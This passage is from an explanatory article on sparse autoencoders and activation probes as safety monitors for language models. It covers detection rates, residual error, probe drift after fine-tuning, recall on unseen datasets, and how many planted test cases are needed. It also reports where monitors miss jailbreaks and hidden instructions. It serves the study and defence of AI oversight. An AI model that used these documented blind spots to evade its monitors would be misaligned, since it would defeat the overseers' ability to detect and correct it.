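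SAEs can also help when developers have no harmful examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tests detectors that learn only from safe data and flag whatever looks different. For one detector, switching to SAE latents raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. The gain is substantial, but the detector still ranks a safe input as more suspicious than a harmful one in about one in five pairs.

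*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) looks for signs of unusual input in the latents. Successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B contained an average of 10.2 of the 100 SAE concepts most correlated with success, while failed ones contained 5.3. Some difference was guaranteed because the concepts were chosen for that correlation, so a detector based on them would need to be tested on new jailbreaks.

In an experiment on images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 score of about 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original representation. The best combinations of latents scored 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The linear classifier used more label information and was scored on its training data, so the true gap is probably smaller.

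### What the residual error contains

Much of the residual error can often be predicted from the original activation, so losing it may do more harm than losing noise would. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this with linear regression on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The regression typically explained about half of the variance in the error vector (range 15% to 72%), and often more than 90% of the variance in its squared length. Independent noise would not be predictable in this way, so the SAEs must be systematically missing some directions.

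A larger SAE may not capture what a smaller one misses. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. At the middle layers they studied, the part of the error that the regression could not predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew at a fixed L0.

The harmful-intent comparison suggests that some of the missing directions matter for safety, but these results do not show that they do. Similar evidence comes from computer vision, where *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) replaced the input to an anomaly detector with an SAE's reconstruction. This lowered the average AUROC over 40 categories from 0.872 to 0.837. The SAE was trained only on calibration images, which new anomalies may not resemble.

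### Six tests and their gaps

No single test covers all these faults:

| Test | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted positives | Missing, dead or absorbed latents, and probes that follow shortcuts | Failures on cases unlike the planted ones |
| Firing counts on live data | Latents that die or become dense | A latent with a normal firing rate that misses one kind of case |
| Checks after the model is retrained | Monitors that no longer fit the model's activations | Faults that existed before the update |
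| Recall on unseen families of cases | Shortcuts specific to the training sources | Failures on families absent from every dataset |
| Monitoring the residual error | Strong signals that the SAE cannot rebuild | Absorbed or mislabelled concepts, which the SAE can rebuild perfectly |
| A second monitor of another kind | Errors specific to the first monitor | Blind spots that both monitors share |

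### How many planted positives are enough

A planted positive is a known example of the event, which the operator passes through the whole monitoring system to see whether an alarm sounds. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that the monitor catches all of n independent examples is (1 − m)^n. To rule out a miss rate of m or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − m), or roughly 3/m

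| Miss rate to rule out | Positives needed if the monitor catches all | Positives needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Planting examples of a rare event saves reviewers from searching for them. If the event occurs in one answer in a million, reviewers would have to label about 299 million ordinary answers to find 299 examples.

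The examples must be independent, though. If an operator writes ten scenarios and paraphrases each one 30 times, the monitor might treat all versions of a scenario alike. The test would then contain ten independent examples instead of 300, and a perfect result would rule out only miss rates above 26%.

The bound also applies only to the average miss rate, not to the miss rate in the worst family. In the earlier example of dangerous chemicals, the monitor missed every passage on nerve agents, which made up 2% of the passages. A random sample of 59 passages has a 30% chance of containing none of them. A perfect score on such a sample would correctly rule out an average miss rate of 5%, but it would not test the monitor on nerve agents. Ruling out a 5% miss rate separately in each of 20 families takes 59 examples per family, or 1,180 in total.

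Planted positives can also differ from ordinary text in style, so a monitor might pass by detecting the style. Weng and colleagues suggest a way around this. They used about 10,000 queries, each paired with a version that a language model had rewritten to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. A good latent should fire on the original but not on the rewrite.

For a reward model, the planted case can be a pair of answers in which the worse one is longer, more confident or more apologetic. The operator should repeat this test during reinforcement learning, because overoptimization can produce answers unlike those in the first test.

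### Firing counts and model updates

Firing counts need no labels, but they reveal only large changes. Suppose a latent normally fires on 100 separate occasions a day. Random variation alone would change the count by about 10, so losing 2% of cases would go unnoticed, and losing 20% would be hard to distinguish from chance. A count of zero would be alarming for this latent, but it may be correct for one that detects a very rare behavior, and then only a planted positive can show whether the latent still works.

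A predictable time for a monitor to fail is after an update to the model it monitors. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and then updated the models. Across 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and random seed, the results depended mainly on the type of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations less precisely, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

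Such drops were also more common for some tasks than others. They occurred in 57% of cases for probes for private information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones. A small fall in AUROC could hide a larger practical loss. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

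Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still present but in a different direction. In a smaller test, Duan also realigned the updated activations without labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it. An operator would still need labelled examples to confirm that such a repair had worked.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem on Qwen2.5-3B, where standard probes lost 8 to 10 AUROC points after the model was fine-tuned on refusals. Probes that describe an activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples degraded less, losing an average of 0.1 to 1.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Both studies concern probes, but SAE latents are computed from the same activations and may become outdated in the same way.

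### Recall on unseen families

Holding out individual examples does not test a monitor on new kinds of cases. In Fomin's experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, but 0.912 on datasets excluded from training. With a fixed threshold, it caught only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when that dataset was excluded. Results for one model also did not carry over to another. On one excluded set of attacks on AI agents, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

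Fomin then looked for SAE latents that the probe relied on only because of a particular dataset. Among the 50 most heavily weighted latents, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma lost at least half their weight when one dataset was left out. Removing the 14 shortcut latents found on Llama changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other latents carried the same information. Finding shortcuts therefore does not guarantee a better monitor, and the developer may need more varied data.

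Holding out datasets imitates deployment imperfectly. If a held-out dataset uses the same style or method as the training datasets, it is not really new to the monitor. The test also does not cover attackers who study the monitor and adapt.

### Residual error as an alarm

Monitoring residual error might reveal a concept that no latent covers, but the signal can be weak. Suppose the squared error averages 100 on ordinary tokens, with a standard deviation of 20. A missing concept of strength 3 adds 9 on average, less than half a standard deviation.

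The regressions of Engels and colleagues suggest a more sensitive alarm that responds to the difference between actual and predicted error. If the prediction explains 90% of the variance, the standard deviation falls to 6.3, and the missing concept adds about 1.4 standard deviations. An alarm set at that level would catch only about half of cases and would still sound on about 8% of ordinary tokens. It might be useful for choosing passages to investigate, but not for blocking answers. The regression also has to train on text that doesn't contain the concept, or it may learn to predict the extra error too.

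### A second monitor of another kind

Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they miss the same cases. Fomin compared the raw-activation probe, using a strict threshold and unseen datasets, with three monitors that read text:

| Type of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
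| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in other text | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| False alarms on harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard and the probe have different strengths, so combining them looks worthwhile. Together they would catch between 53.1% and 80.5% of hidden instructions, depending on how much their detections overlap, and about 66% if their errors were independent. Their combined false alarm rate could be as high as 6.7%.

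Monitors with different designs can still miss the same inputs. Biswas tested three released text detectors from two developers and found that all three confidently missed hidden instructions that changed the model's behavior without containing harmful words. A general language model used as a judge missed them too. An operator should measure how often two monitors miss the same planted positives before relying on the second as a backup.

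### Exploration without completeness

Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring unexpected behavior and finding faults in datasets. An SAE does not have to be complete for this, because a person can read the passage where a latent fires, test the explanation and reject it if it is wrong. The latent for question marks, for example, exposed a flaw in the team's data.

This is a good defence of SAEs as a source of leads, but it does not make their silence reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden bad habit, and an SAE would reveal it 60% of the time, with no false alarms. If the SAE shows nothing, the chance falls only to

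(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

If the monitor would detect the habit 95% of the time, the same lack of an alarm would lower the chance that the habit is present to about 0.6%. To rely on that figure, the operator needs test cases similar enough to the habit to support the 95% detection rate.
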